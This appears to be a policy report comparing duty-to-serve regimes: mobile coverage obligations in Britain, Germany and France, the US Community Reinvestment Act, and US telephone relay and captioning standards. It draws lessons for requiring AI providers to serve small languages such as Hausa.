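Mobile networks need radio frequencies, and operators that use the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so governments license the frequencies. When a regulator sells or renews a licence, it can require the operator to cover places that would be unprofitable to serve. This imposes a duty to serve without a levy fund.

### How the discount works

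Bidders pay less for a licence that carries a coverage obligation, because they subtract the obligation's net cost from their offer. Suppose a licence without the obligation is worth £500 million to an operator. Covering remote areas would cost £250 million and bring in £50 million from new customers, so the net cost is £200 million. The operator will pay at most £300 million for the licence with the obligation.

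In many auctions nobody can see how large this discount is. In December 2018 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, proposed to make it explicit. Its *Award of the 700 MHz and 3.6-3.8 GHz spectrum bands* proposed letting operators bid for one of two obligations to cover at least 90% of the UK's land, in return for up to £300–400 million off the price of their frequencies, with £350 million as the central figure.

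Competition could reduce the discount. If the operator in the example had one rival, whose net cost of meeting the obligation was £260 million, the rival would drop out once the discount fell below that amount. The operator would win the obligation at a discount of about £260 million and gain £60 million. This resembles a reverse auction, except that the government pays by collecting less for the licence.

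Ofcom set the maximum near the top of its cost estimate of £170–340 million, because too low a maximum might attract no bids. It estimated the benefits to society at £400–500 million or more. The maximum also limited how much auction revenue the state would give up. In one of Ofcom's examples, the maximum is 50, and the best bids total 100 without the obligation and 70 with it. The loss of 30 is below the maximum, so Ofcom awards the obligation. If the best bids without it total 125, the loss of 55 exceeds the maximum, so Ofcom sells the frequencies without the obligation. Part of such a loss can come from frequencies going to an operator that values them less.

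Taxpayers pay for the discount. It doesn't raise phone bills as the American levy does, but its cost is harder to notice because it never appears as spending.

### The British agreement

Ofcom never held that auction. Its *Releasing airwaves for mobile services next year* dropped the obligations and the discounts in October 2019. The four mobile operators instead signed the Shared Rural Network agreement with the government in March 2020. Ofcom's *Shared Rural Network Coverage Obligations* (2024) describes the agreement as a response to the auction proposals, so the prospect of obligations evidently gave the operators a reason to negotiate.

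The government committed £501 million and the operators £532 million, though it is unclear how much they have actually invested (Jackson, 2026, *50 Government funded rural 4G mobile mast upgrades now LIVE in England*). The two auctioned obligations could have cost the public up to £700 million on the central estimate, although competition might have reduced that. They would have bound at most two operators, whereas the agreement binds all four.

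Each operator had to cover 88% of the UK's land by 30 June 2024 with its own money, and then 90% by the end of January 2027 with public help. The government and the operators changed the agreement in July 2025, lowering the second target to 89.2%, according to Ofcom's *Shared Rural Network (SRN) coverage obligations*. Ofcom wrote the targets into the operators' existing licences with their consent, and told them that trading the licences or merging would not release them from the obligations.

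Of the four operators, only the operator Three missed the 2024 deadline, falling short of both the UK target and its separate target for Scotland. It reported reaching them on 22 August, less than eight weeks late. According to Ofcom's *Shared Rural Network (SRN) Coverage Obligations* (2024), the regulator checked this by driving about 2,500 miles with measuring equipment, mostly in Scotland and Wales, and took no enforcement action.

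The share of land with good 4G coverage from all four operators rose from 66% at the start of 2020 to 84% in January 2026, according to Ofcom's *Connected Nations update* (2026). Much of the remaining work is in areas that no operator covered. By November 2026, 175 government-funded mast upgrades were in service. Most were on masts the government had already built for the emergency services, so the operators could share them instead of each building their own.

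### Missed targets in Germany and France

Germany's three established operators and the newcomer 1&1 paid €6.5 billion in a 2019 auction, according to heise online's *Federal Network Agency extends rights of use for mobile radio frequencies*. 1&1 faced lighter conditions than its rivals but still failed to put 1,000 5G base stations into service on time. Tomás (2023) reported in *German government to fine 1&1 for missing 5G coverage goals* that the Bundesnetzagentur had opened proceedings that could lead to a fine.

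How far 1&1 was to blame is disputed. The company had contracted to put its antennas at sites used by Vodafone, a competitor. heise online's *Bundeskartellamt* reports the German cartel office's preliminary view that Vodafone had hindered the rollout. Only a fraction of the agreed sites were usable, while Vodafone had upgraded its own network, including at sites meant for 1&1. A duty to serve is harder to enforce when a provider depends on a competitor to fulfil it. A small AI company that builds a Hausa service on a larger developer's model would be in a similar position.

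1&1 (2025) reports that its network reached 25% of German households by December 2025, in time for its next deadline. The regulator also used the extension of the established operators' licences to help 1&1, requiring those operators to negotiate with it over access to low frequencies, which travel further and pass through walls more easily. In February 2026 the regulator began consulting on an order to share such frequencies (Bundesnetzagentur, *Consultation on an order for cooperative shared use of equivalent radio spectrum*, 2026).

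Lawsuits have reopened the award of the frequencies. *Stellungnahme zur Anhörung der BNetzA zu frequenzregulatorischen Aspekten beim weiteren Vorgehen*, a submission by the broadband trade association BREKO, cites two judgments of August 2024 and a later decision by the Federal Administrative Court. According to VKU's *Stellungnahme zur Anhörung zu frequenzregulatorischen Aspekten beim weiteren Vorgehen im Verfahren BK1-17/001* (2026), the regulator was again asking companies how it should proceed in December 2025, more than six years after the auction.

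In 2018, France and its mobile operators reached an agreement known as the New Deal Mobile. The operators agreed to extend fast mobile internet across their networks and to join a programme for poorly covered areas, which ministers identify by decree. The regulator, Arcep, then wrote these promises into the operators' licences. For one operator, Free Mobile, it did so at the company's request, according to a later Arcep decision. A government statement published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, explains that Arcep can punish breaches because the obligations are in the licences. The AI companies' New Delhi commitments have no such legal force.

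Arcep's power to impose sanctions comes from article L. 36-11 of the French postal and electronic communications code. An Arcep press release reproduced by Lexing (2014) sets out the procedure:

1. Arcep investigates and closes the case if the operator's answers are satisfactory.
2. Otherwise it issues a formal notice, which orders the operator to comply by a set date.
3. If the operator misses that date, the panel that issued the notice can refer the case to a separate panel.
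4. The second panel decides whether to impose a sanction.

Arcep used the second step, a notice, against the operator SFR in September 2023. Its *Décision n° 2023-2054-RDPI* (2023) ordered the company to meet its obligations on both poorly covered areas and fast mobile internet. An operator that catches up by the deadline pays no fine.

Arcep (2025) credits the 2018 agreement with reducing the areas without mobile coverage. Arcep is partly judging its own work, but it also reports that France's Court of Audit praised the programme's execution and oversight.

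In these cases, the regulators mainly used their powers to get the promised coverage, even if it came late. That is often sensible, since fining an operator doesn't itself provide coverage. But an operator that expects a few months' grace has less reason to finish on time.

### How the definition of coverage decides the result

British mobile networks look nearly complete or clearly unfinished depending on what Ofcom counts. The indoor figures come from thinkbroadband's *Ofcom Connected Nations Report 2025*, and the figure for each operator's land coverage comes from Jackson.

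| What counts as 4G coverage in the UK | Coverage | Date of data |
|---|---|---|
| Outside homes and businesses, each operator | At least 99% | January 2026 |
| Land, from at least one operator | 96% | January 2026 |
| Land, each operator | 89–90% | July 2025 |
| Land, from all four operators | 84% | January 2026 |
| Inside rural homes and businesses | 78–84% | July 2025 |

A coverage target can be based on households or land. If 95% of a region's households live in towns that take up 10% of its land, an operator can meet a 95% household target by covering only the towns, leaving nine-tenths of the region without a signal. A land target prevents this, but it counts a square kilometre of empty moor the same as a square kilometre of village. The Shared Rural Network therefore adds targets for roads and buildings. AI regulators would face a similar choice between counting speakers and counting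 languages. In a country with 100 languages, a provider might reach 90% of the population by supporting only the ten largest.

National averages also let regions with weak coverage stay that way. Consumer Scotland, a public consumer body, reports that 9% of Scotland's land has no 4G from any operator, compared with 4% for the UK. The British licences set a minimum for each nation, but the operator EE must cover 94% of England and only 81% of Scotland by 2027. Austria goes further by naming places. The Telekom-Control-Kommission's *Bescheid F 4/25* concerns an operator that must serve 349 specified districts, so it cannot choose the cheapest ones.

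**Predicted or measured signal.** Operators certified their own compliance with an earlier British target, which was to offer voice calls across 90% of the land by the end of 2017. The Shared Rural Network uses the operators' computer predictions, which Ofcom compares with measurements from its own vehicles. Ofcom accepts an error of 3 decibels in either direction, so a signal can have half the predicted power and still be within the margin. Ofcom expects the predictions to be accurate for the country and its regions, but not for every location, so someone can live in a "covered" area and have no usable signal.

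Measurements from customers' phones miss the places with the worst service. Ofcom's *Mobile Matters* (2026) draws on more than 225 million data points, but phones supply data only where they have a connection. Statistics from an AI product's users could mislead in the same way, because they would leave out people who gave up after a few useless answers in Twi.

Regulators can set coverage obligations for outdoor or indoor signal. The Shared Rural Network's target is for outdoor signal. In France, a customer with no signal at home has no claim against the operator, according to Médiation Télécom, the industry's mediation service. But a British licence issued in 2013 required the operator O2 to provide indoor data coverage at 98% of premises by the end of 2017, and Ofcom confirmed that it had done so.

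The required speed matters too, and it becomes outdated. The Shared Rural Network promises 2 megabits per second, while Ofcom now considers at least 5 necessary for good performance. Some British licences still contain a condition of 0.768 megabits per second, which applies only when few people are using the mast. An AI standard written for the models of 2026 could become meaningless much sooner.

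Ofcom tried to anticipate how operators might meet an obligation without improving coverage much. Its abandoned auction plan would have required 500 new rural masts, which an operator could have supplied cheaply by putting small transmitters beside existing ones. Ofcom's *Coverage obligations in the 700 MHz and 3.6-3.8 GHz spectrum award* therefore proposed a minimum power, a minimum distance from existing masts and site inspections. Similarly, under the Shared Rural Network, operators could not count government-funded coverage towards the 88% they had promised to reach with their own money.

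### What could replace the licence

Mobile operators accept these obligations because they need scarce radio frequencies that only the state can license to them. Their masts also have to stand in the country they serve, where a regulator can inspect them. The state can refuse to renew a licence or, in a serious case, withdraw it. Withdrawal is awkward because it would cut off the operator's customers, but the operator still has to seek renewal when the licence expires.

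In most countries an AI provider needs no such licence. It can answer questions in Hausa from a data centre on another continent, and its use of a language does not prevent anyone else from using that language. A parliament could create a licence for AI providers, but some developers might leave a small country's market rather than accept it.

Permission to build a data centre is the closest physical equivalent to a mobile phone licence. Land and electricity connections are local and often scarce, so a government could attach a language requirement to them. This would help only countries where developers want to build, and a developer could often choose a neighbouring country instead.

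Access to public data would suit small languages better. A state may hold parliamentary recordings, schoolbooks and radio archives that have no equivalent elsewhere. It could license them to developers on condition that the resulting product passes a test in that language. But a developer could avoid this obligation by declining the data. The state also cannot easily take data back once a developer has trained a model on it, although it can withhold new material. It would also need to keep access free for universities and local companies, which may be the most likely to use the data well.

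Public contracts work much like the licence discount. Suppose a ministry's contract would earn a developer $500,000 in profit, but adding the required language costs $2 million, as in the earlier example. The developer will refuse unless the ministry pays at least $1.5 million more. If the contract would earn $5 million, the developer could add two languages and still make a profit. Large buyers therefore have much more influence than small ones. Governments whose citizens share a language, such as Hausa in Nigeria and Niger, could require it in a joint contract and split the cost.

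## The Community Reinvestment Act: a graded duty to serve poor neighbourhoods

Under the Community Reinvestment Act, which the US Congress passed in 1977, government examiners grade how well each bank meets the credit needs of the communities where it operates, including the poorer ones. If the grade is low, regulators can refuse to let the bank expand. The Act doesn't set banks a fixed target like those in mobile licences, which specify how much of the country an operator must cover and by when.

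Congress passed the Community Reinvestment Act in 1977 to undo redlining, the practice of refusing loans in poor and mostly Black or Hispanic neighbourhoods, which a government agency had shaded red on its maps in the 1930s. *Banking on a Curve* (Conti-Brown and Feinstein, 2023) explains that earlier civil rights laws prohibited discrimination but did not require banks to look for customers in these places. Congress now expected banks to take active steps to serve them.

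### How an examination works

Three federal agencies examine the banks they supervise: the OCC (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency), the FDIC (Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) and the Federal Reserve. They do so roughly every three years, according to the Richmond Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks.

1. The bank proposes its assessment area, the territory on which examiners will judge it. This normally consists of the cities or counties where it has branches or cash machines that take deposits.
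2. Examiners identify the poorer neighbourhoods in that area. A neighbourhood counts if its median family income is below 80% of the median for the wider area.
3. They look at how much the bank lends in those neighbourhoods and to poorer borrowers elsewhere in the area. Large banks also face tests on their investments and services, but lending makes up at least half of the grade.
4. They take account of the bank's capacity and the local economy. No rule sets a minimum number of loans, and the law expects banks to lend safely.
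5. The agency publishes one of four ratings: Outstanding, Satisfactory, Needs to Improve or Substantial Noncompliance. Illegal credit practices, such as discrimination, have cost some banks one or two levels.

The main sanction for a low rating is that regulators can delay or deny a bank's application to merge or open a branch. Since 1999 a bank has also needed at least a Satisfactory rating to enter businesses such as insurance. These threats matter most to banks that want to grow. *Branching Out Inequality*, by Cespedes, Jiang and colleagues, found that banks which merged and opened branches more often also responded more strongly to the act.

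Congress made the ratings public in 1989, which gave community groups evidence to use when opposing bank mergers. Banks responded by pledging about $4 trillion between 1997 and 2005. *Assessing the Community Reinvestment Act's Role in the Financial Crisis* (Bhutta and Ringo, 2015) says that many of these pledges probably changed little. It cites a Citigroup manager who testified that the bank would have made most of the loans anyway. In the largest pledge, $800 billion from JPMorgan Chase, less than a quarter of the loans were for the borrowers and neighbourhoods that the act targets.

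### Whether banks lent more

The best evidence on lending comes from 2013, when the federal government split the Philadelphia statistical area in two, separating the city and one neighbouring county from three richer suburban counties. Because examiners compare each neighbourhood's income with that of its wider area, the limit for counting as poor fell from $61,120 to $43,360 in the part containing the city. A neighbourhood there with a median income of $50,000 therefore stopped counting as poor, although nothing about it had changed.

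Ding and Nakamura (2020), in *Don't Know What You Got Till It's Gone*, compared 102 neighbourhoods that lost their status in this way with 150 similar ones nearby whose status did not change. Over the next two years, the number of home-purchase loans from banks covered by the act grew by 6.2% in the neighbourhoods that lost their status and 21.7% in the others. Lending by mortgage companies outside the act grew by more than 35% in both groups, so weaker demand for homes is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Depending on the statistical model, losing the status reduced the banks' lending by 10% to 20%.

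Mortgage companies not covered by the act replaced about half of the lost loans. The remaining fall in total lending was too small to distinguish from chance. Borrowers also got more loans backed by the Federal Housing Administration, which generally cost more than ordinary mortgages. The act may therefore have affected the price of credit as well as the amount.

The new map also made 80 suburban neighbourhoods eligible, but this had little effect there. Ding and Nakamura suggest that lenders already served these richer neighbourhoods well. A duty to serve can add much only where the market underserves people.

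Most other researchers have compared neighbourhoods just below the 80% limit with those just above it. Cespedes and colleagues found 2% more mortgage lending below the limit. An earlier study by Bhutta found 3% more between 1997 and 2002 but no effect from 2004 to 2006, when lenders were offering credit freely everywhere. Some studies found no effect. Comparing only neighbourhoods near the limit may miss larger effects in much poorer ones.

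### Whether the loans were riskier

Critics of the act argue that it pushed banks to lend to people who could not repay. Agarwal, Benmelech and colleagues (2012), in *Did the Community Reinvestment Act (CRA) Lead to Risky Lending?*, compared banks undergoing an examination with other banks lending in the same neighbourhood in the same month. In the six quarters around an examination, the examined banks lent about 5% more. Those loans were 15% more likely to be behind on payments a year later (for example, 46 in 1,000 instead of 40). The effects were largest at big banks and between 2004 and 2006, when banks could easily sell risky loans to investors.

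Other economists doubt that examinations caused this pattern. Examiners mostly look at loans made well before they arrive, so a bank gains little by lending more at the last minute. Bhutta and Ringo add that lending to richer borrowers and neighbourhoods rose too, which suggests another cause. Agarwal and colleagues have a partial answer. Every loan in a poor neighbourhood counts in the examination, so banks may prefer the better-off applicants there. This could explain the extra lending to richer borrowers, but it explains the extra lending in richer neighbourhoods less well.

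The think tank CEPR objects that banks may simply have changed the timing of their loans. A bank that makes 105 loans instead of 100 while examiners are watching, and 95 afterwards, has not lent any more overall. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that the same design could understate the act's effect, because it misses any extra lending that banks do all the time.

Even if the result is right, the act probably played little part in the financial crisis. Bhutta and Ringo report that only 6% of higher-priced loans in 2005 and 2006 were made by banks to the people and places the act covers. Loans related to the act also fell into arrears less than half as often as loans in poorer neighbourhoods generally. A later study linked the crisis to the act's 1995 rules, but *Reexamining the 'Role of the Community Reinvestment Act in Mortgage Supply'* (Brevoort, 2024) found that the study had dated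 the rules two and a half years too late, and that the link disappeared when the date was corrected.

### Why almost every bank passes

Conti-Brown and Feinstein collected 78,642 ratings from 1990 to 2021. Examiners rated 82% of banks Satisfactory and 14% Outstanding. The table adds more recent figures from JD Supra's *Do CRA Performance Ratings Indicate a Change in Regulatory Enforcement?*.

| Period | Ratings below Satisfactory |
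|---|---|
| 1991 | 10.4% |
| Mid-1990s | 7.6% |
| 2000 to 2025 | 1.9% |
| First half of 2021 | 0.5% |
| 2025, results published by September | 1.9% |

In December 2025 the OCC published ratings for 33 banks, and all of them passed, according to Orrick's *OCC releases CRA evaluations for December 2025* (2026).

Conti-Brown and Feinstein think examiners are too generous. They find it implausible that nearly every bank serves its community well when about 3.7 million Americans live in areas with no bank branch within ten miles. They also point out that banks' fees fund much of the regulators' work and that a bank can change its legal form to get a different regulator, so a strict agency risks losing income to a lenient one.

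NCRC, a coalition of community groups, also blames the scale in *Do CRA Ratings Reflect Differences in Performance*, arguing that four grades are too few to tell banks apart. NCRC (2020) also describes how banks buy loans to poorer borrowers shortly before an examination, and how some of these loans change hands repeatedly. Several banks may then get credit for the same mortgage.

A high pass rate could also mean that the threat of failing leads banks to do enough to pass. Banks know roughly what examiners expect, and those that want to expand have good reason to meet it. Bhutta and Ringo also stress that regulators designed the examinations to avoid pushing banks into unsafe loans. JD Supra finds no sign of new leniency in 2025, since the failure rate matched the average of the previous 24 years, but the standard may have been low throughout.

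The Philadelphia study gives the defenders some support. Banks lent less in neighbourhoods that stopped counting towards their examinations, so they evidently cared about the examinations even though almost every bank passes. The lack of branches in some places is also weak evidence that examiners grade generously. A county with no branches usually falls outside every bank's assessment area, so even a strict examiner would not mark a bank down for it.

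Still, when nearly all banks get the same grade, regulators cannot use it to choose between applications, and residents cannot tell which bank to complain about. Conti-Brown and Feinstein would grade on a curve, with a fixed share of banks receiving a low rating. This would make the grades more informative, but some banks would get a low rating even in a year when all of them had improved. Anyone who grades AI providers would also have to choose between a curve and a fixed standard.

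### Lenders outside the act

The act covers banks that take insured deposits. It exempts credit unions and mortgage companies that take no deposits, which mattered little in 1977 because banks dominated lending. By the time Conti-Brown and Feinstein wrote, the country's two largest mortgage lenders, Quicken Loans and United Shore, were exempt. A bank's own online loans can also escape scrutiny if the borrowers live far from its branches.

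Competition from exempt lenders can also drive banks away from poor areas. Suppose a bank's branches in a county add $1 million a year to its profits, and the extra lending it needs to pass its examination costs $600,000, so the bank stays. If mortgage companies then take enough customers to reduce that profit to $500,000, the bank does better by closing its branches, which also ends its duty there.

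Cespedes and colleagues found this pattern in the years after the financial crisis. They compared banks for which a bad rating would be especially damaging with other banks in the same county and year. When the exempt lenders' market share grew by 30 percentage points, the first group closed 1.8 more branches per million people than the second and cut its small business loans by 19.6% more. The closures were mostly in areas with below-average incomes, and other lenders did not fully replace the lost credit.

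They use an economic model to estimate that the act reduced lending by up to 2.3% in the poorest 22% of counties and increased it by up to 8.3% in the rest. Their estimates for total lending range from a 0.5% fall to a 7.6% rise. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions and are less certain than the findings on branch closures, but they suggest that a duty can help poor neighbourhoods in rich regions while harming poor regions.

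A duty that covered only the largest AI developers would create a similar boundary. If complying raised their prices, some customers would switch to open-weight models, whose developers might be exempt. In the European games, most of these models did far worse in Irish than the commercial ones. A small company that built a medical chatbot on such a model could then give Irish speakers worse answers than before, without anyone breaking the law.

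Which languages the duty covers matters as much as which companies it covers. If a developer had to meet a standard only in the languages it claims to support, it could avoid the standard for Hausa by no longer claiming to support it, much as a bank can avoid its duty in an area by closing its branches there. Lawmakers could instead apply the standard to specified languages spoken in each country where the developer sells its products. This would be harder to avoid, although a developer could still stop selling in a small country.

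Extending the duty to everyone would cause other problems. A university that releases an open-weight model cannot correct copies already downloaded, and it may not have $2 million to spend on each language. For risky uses such as medical advice, it would make more sense to place a safety duty on whoever offers the service to the public, whichever model they use. Small clinics would need help with testing, but patients would have the same protection whether their provider was large or small.

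In earlier research, Cespedes and others found that some banks stayed small to avoid the stricter examinations for larger banks. If obligations increased gradually with size, an AI company would have less reason to stop growing just below a size threshold.

### The 2023 reform and its reversal

The main rules for examinations date from 1995, before online banking was common. In October 2023 the three agencies agreed on a major overhaul. For large banks, it would have introduced numerical benchmarks that compared each bank with its peers (Getter, 2024, *Modernization of the Community Reinvestment Act*). It would also have let examiners consider loans that banks made outside their branch areas.

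Banking associations sued, arguing that the agencies had gone beyond what the 1977 act allows. A federal court in Texas found that they would probably win and blocked the new rules in March 2024, before they took effect. In July 2025 the agencies proposed to withdraw the new rules and return to the 1995 ones, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint proposal to rescind 2023 Community Reinvestment Act final rule* (2025).

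A year later, the OCC and FDIC dropped their appeal and, on 31 July 2026, proposed another set of rules without the Federal Reserve. Mayer Brown's *Here We Go Again* (2026) explains that banks would face the full set of tests only if they had more than $10 billion in assets, up from about $1.6 billion now. Sweet's *Regulators propose overhaul to law governing how banks lend to low-and-middle income* (2026) reports that only 86 banks, or roughly 3%, would remain in that group. Examiners would also give more weight to lending and stop considering where a large bank has branches.

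The OCC and FDIC say the changes would reduce unnecessary work and return the focus to credit. Banks could also ask in advance whether a project would count, as under the 2023 overhaul. But the proposal would restrict which grants count, and NCRC's chief executive, Jesse Van Tol, expects grants to fall significantly in rural areas. A bank with $5 billion in assets would also get the lighter examination from the OCC or FDIC but the full one from the Federal Reserve, giving it a new reason to change regulators.

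The public had until 13 October 2026 to comment. House Democrats asked for more time to study the proposal, which runs to more than 400 pages (Sanneh, 2026, *House Dems seek extended comment period on Trump CRA rewrite*). Mayer Brown thought the new rules were unlikely to become final in 2026. Examiners continue to use the 1995 rules until the new ones are final.

The OCC and FDIC have also asked the Texas court to enter a final judgment against them. The judgment they propose would bar both agencies from writing rules that assess a bank's retail lending outside the areas where it has deposit-taking facilities. If the court agrees, a later government would probably need Congress to change the act before these agencies could examine online lending nationwide.

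## Relay services and captions for deaf people

Since 1991, American regulators have set some numerical standards for telephone relay services, which translate between a deaf caller and a hearing person. Bank examiners, by contrast, judge whether service is adequate without fixed numbers. Speech recognition now does part of the relay work, so relay is the closest precedent for a quality standard on AI.

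### How relay works and who pays

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 makes telephone companies responsible for relay services. A company can run the service itself, use another firm or rely on a state programme that the FCC has certified. The law requires relay to be "functionally equivalent" to ordinary telephone service, so that deaf people and people with speech disabilities can use the telephone much as others do.

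In the original relay service, a deaf person types a message to a relay centre, where a communications assistant reads it aloud to the hearing person and types the reply. The FCC added video relay in 2000, in which an assistant interprets American Sign Language over a video link. In 2007 it added internet captioned telephone service, which lets people who can speak but have trouble hearing read captions while they listen to the other person.

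Users pay nothing extra for relay. A levy fund, separate from the general universal service fund, pays the providers for each minute. The FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), an order issued in June, sets these rates for the year to June 2027:

| Service | Payment per minute |
|---|---|
| Video relay, small provider | $8.61 |
| Video relay, large provider | $6.96 for the first million minutes a month, then $4.35 |
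| Text relay over the internet | $2.27 |
| Telephone captions with a human assistant | $1.45 |
| Telephone captions by speech recognition alone | $0.95 |

The relay fund needs $1.56 billion for the year, and nearly all of it comes from a charge of about 2.3% on telephone revenue. That rate is far below the general fund's 48.3%, partly because relay services cost much less and partly because the relay charge also applies to revenue from calls within a state, which the general fund's charge excludes. On the general fund's narrower base, raising the same $1.56 billion would require a rate of 5% to 6%.

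The best-known quality standard, which the FCC (2005) traces back to 1991, requires providers to answer 85% of calls within 10 seconds. A provider with 10,000 calls a day can let 1,500 callers wait longer. For captioned calls, providers measure waiting times themselves every day and send the FCC data on each call. The rules for assistants are much vaguer. The FCC's *Mandatory minimum standards* (2021) requires "competent skills in typing, grammar, spelling", which leaves open how many mistakes assistants may make.

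Another FCC rule from 1991 required text relay services to support ASCII, a computer text format, because the agency expected it to replace the older Baudot format. Baudot remained dominant, so the rule was soon out of date. The FCC did not repeal it until August 2026, although callers had used ASCII for no more than 87 minutes in three months of 2022. Providers had to maintain the equipment in the meantime. A law that required AI developers to use a particular technique for a language, instead of setting how good the result must be, could become outdated in the same way.

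### What payment by the minute led to

Paying providers by the minute rewards them for every call, even those nobody needs. According to the Justice Department, the owners of Viable, a video relay company in Maryland, conspired from 2007 to pay people to make fake calls. Prosecutors also charged the owners and employees of call centres that produced fraudulent minutes for Viable. The two brothers who ran Viable admitted to defrauding the programme of at least $20 million. DeafNetwork reports that one was sentenced to nine years in prison and the other to 55 months, and that they were among 26 people indicted nationwide in November 2009.

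Calls that really took place could also be fraudulent. In 2012 the US government accused AT&T of knowingly billing for text relay calls by criminals abroad, who used stolen credit cards to order goods from American shops. The shops heard only the relay assistant's voice. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. alleges fraud in AT&T Internet calling service for the deaf* (2012) reports the allegation that such callers placed up to 95% of the calls in AT&T's programme.

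The FCC tightened the rules between 2011 and 2013. It stopped video relay assistants from working at home, barred providers from using uncertified call centres and restricted calls from abroad. It also ordered a central database to verify each video relay user's identity. It has since relaxed some of these rules, and assistants may now handle up to 80% of a provider's video minutes from home.

These precautions still restrict some honest users. A deaf American abroad can use video relay to call the United States, but the fund's rules do not cover calls to a local number at an American embassy. In 2024, the State Department asked the FCC to change this, and the FCC's January 2026 proposal on relay services would do so.

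Captioned telephone service became expensive without anyone having to invent calls. The FCC's *IP CTS Modernization and Reform* (2018) gives the figures.

| | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Captioned minutes | 29 million | 362 million |
| Average cost per minute | $2.06 | $1.23 |
| Payment per minute | $1.76 | $1.95 |

The FCC had tied providers' payment to what states paid for an older captioning service. As use of the internet version grew, its cost per minute fell, but the payment went up. At the 2017 figures, providers would receive about $705 million a year for a service that cost them about $446 million. This gave them a financial incentive to sign up more users, whether or not they needed captions. On some phones, users could raise the volume only by turning captions on, so the fund paid for captions even when the user only wanted a louder call.

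In 2018 the FCC cut the rate in two steps, to $1.75 and then $1.58, which it expected to save at least $399 million over two years. It made providers separate the volume control from the captions and tell users that each captioned minute costs money. It also prohibited them from serving people who do not need captions. In 2019 the FCC adopted rules for verifying caption users through the central database, but by January 2026 it had still not announced that the database was ready for them.

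A fund that paid AI developers for each conversation in Hausa would have both problems. Programs could hold paid conversations with each other at almost no cost, and a payment based on today's costs would soon be too high if computing became cheaper. Paying for a model that passes a test in Hausa would avoid the first problem, but the fund would still need to know whether anyone used the model.

### Captions by speech recognition alone

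Before 2018, most captioning involved some speech recognition. An assistant listened to the caller and repeated the words to software trained on the assistant's voice, then corrected some of the mistakes. In June 2018 the FCC ruled that providers could be paid for captions made with or without an assistant. It expected automatic captions to be faster, cheaper and more private, and to keep working when a storm closed a call centre.

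Jessica Rosenworcel, then an FCC commissioner, objected that the agency was allowing automation before it had dealt with quality standards, according to Hearing Review's *FCC Proposes Automating Phone Captioning* (2018). The FCC had relied on tests by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Speech Technology's *Clear2Connect Coalition Strongly Opposes FCC Decision on Captioning with Automatic Speech Recognition* reports the coalition's criticisms that MITRE had used a small sample and ideal laboratory conditions, and had tested different technologies in different ways. These are serious weaknesses if the aim is to compare software with human assistants on real calls. The FCC also published recommendations that later tests use larger samples that represent the people who depend on captions.

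The FCC gave its first conditional approval for fully automatic captions to the company MachineGenius, as Next TV's *FCC (Conditionally) OKs First Automatic IP Captioning* reports. Later tests showed that automatic captions could appear within one or two seconds on average, according to the FCC's *Captioned Telephone Services Quality Metrics* (2021). In January 2026 the FCC wrote that automatic captions were often at least as accurate as human captions, citing tests at its own laboratory.

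An average can still hide callers whom the software understands badly, such as people with strong accents or slurred speech. In May 2024 accessibility organisations asked the FCC to let users switch to a human assistant at any point in a call. This would help with these callers, provided the user notices the software's mistakes.

The FCC proposed numerical limits on delay and errors in 2020 but was still developing them in January 2026. MITRE's *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (2024), the report of a working group of providers, researchers and deaf people's organisations, helps explain why. Even the definition of delay affects how providers behave. If the measurement ends when a word first appears, providers gain by showing a quick guess. If it ends when the final version appears, correcting a mistake worsens their score.

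The level of caption quality to require is also in dispute. The working group agreed unanimously that truly equivalent captions might not yet be possible, and that the FCC should distinguish what is feasible from what users need. A standard based on current performance would be easy to meet but might leave out people with severe hearing loss, who cannot fill gaps in the captions by listening. The group had not surveyed a large sample of users, which it called a significant weakness.

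The FCC does not want providers to test their own accuracy. Measuring how long callers wait is simple, but testing captions involves many choices about voices, topics and background noise. The FCC therefore proposed that it or a body chosen jointly by the providers run the tests, using calls that assistants cannot recognise as tests. It also asked whether to withhold payment from a provider that fails, which would be a strong sanction because the fund is the provider's source of income for the service. Most AI developers receive no comparable payment that a regulator could withhold.

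Automation has also created a billing problem. Some companies offer automatic text relay and automatic captions in the same app, using much the same software. A company earns $22.71 for a ten-minute call billed as text relay and $9.50 for one billed as captions. The FCC worries that companies will label calls as text relay, or design the app to steer users towards it.

### How an error count can miss a harmful mistake

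The simplest measure of caption accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of missing, wrong or wrongly inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. Its main weakness is that it counts every error equally, as MITRE shows with the sentence "I am not allergic to penicillin". If the captions leave out "am", the reader will still understand, but if they leave out "not", a doctor who relies on them could draw the opposite conclusion. Both captions have one error in six words, an error rate of 17%.

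Another method, called NER, counts a minor error as 0.25, a standard error as 0.5 and a serious error as 1. The score is the share of words left after subtracting these weighted errors.

| Caption | Word error rate | NER score |
|---|---|---|
| I not allergic to penicillin | 17% | (6 − 0.25) / 6 = 96% |
| I am allergic to penicillin | 17% | (6 − 1) / 6 = 83% |

The weights distinguish the two mistakes, but someone has to decide how serious each error is, and judges may disagree. MITRE's group recommended using the word error rate until researchers find something better. A captioners' organisation on the panel objected to relying on that measure alone.

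Weighting errors by severity does not solve the problem in a long conversation. In a call of 1,500 words, the missing "not" lowers the NER score by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a provider could meet a 98% standard with 30 mistakes as serious as this one. The caption is also grammatical, so the reader has no reason to doubt it. An AI model that gives fluent but dangerous medical advice poses the same problem, so an average score would need to be paired with a separate limit on harmful errors.

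### Television captions

American broadcasters and cable companies have a broader captioning duty than telephone companies do, but no numerical standard for quality. They must caption all new programmes in English and Spanish unless an exemption applies. Since 2014 the captions have also had to be accurate, complete, synchronous with the sound and placed where they do not hide important parts of the picture. This rule is easy to apply when a programme has no captions for its last ten minutes, but harder to apply to a live broadcast with a few errors in every sentence, because it sets no limit on errors.

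Enforcement depends partly on self-certification. According to the FCC's *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (2026), the agency told programme makers in 2016 to register and certify that they complied, but ten years later it had still not set a date for this to begin. In the meantime, cable companies and other distributors had to make their "best efforts" to get certificates from their suppliers.

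In August 2026 the FCC exempted many small programme makers from captioning paperwork, including community groups whose channel files a certificate for them. The Desk (2026) reports an estimated saving of half an hour a year for each of about 290,000 programme makers, or $2.43 million in total, which is only about $8 each. Programme makers' duty to provide captions did not change, and the certificates were never strong evidence of quality, so viewers probably lose little.

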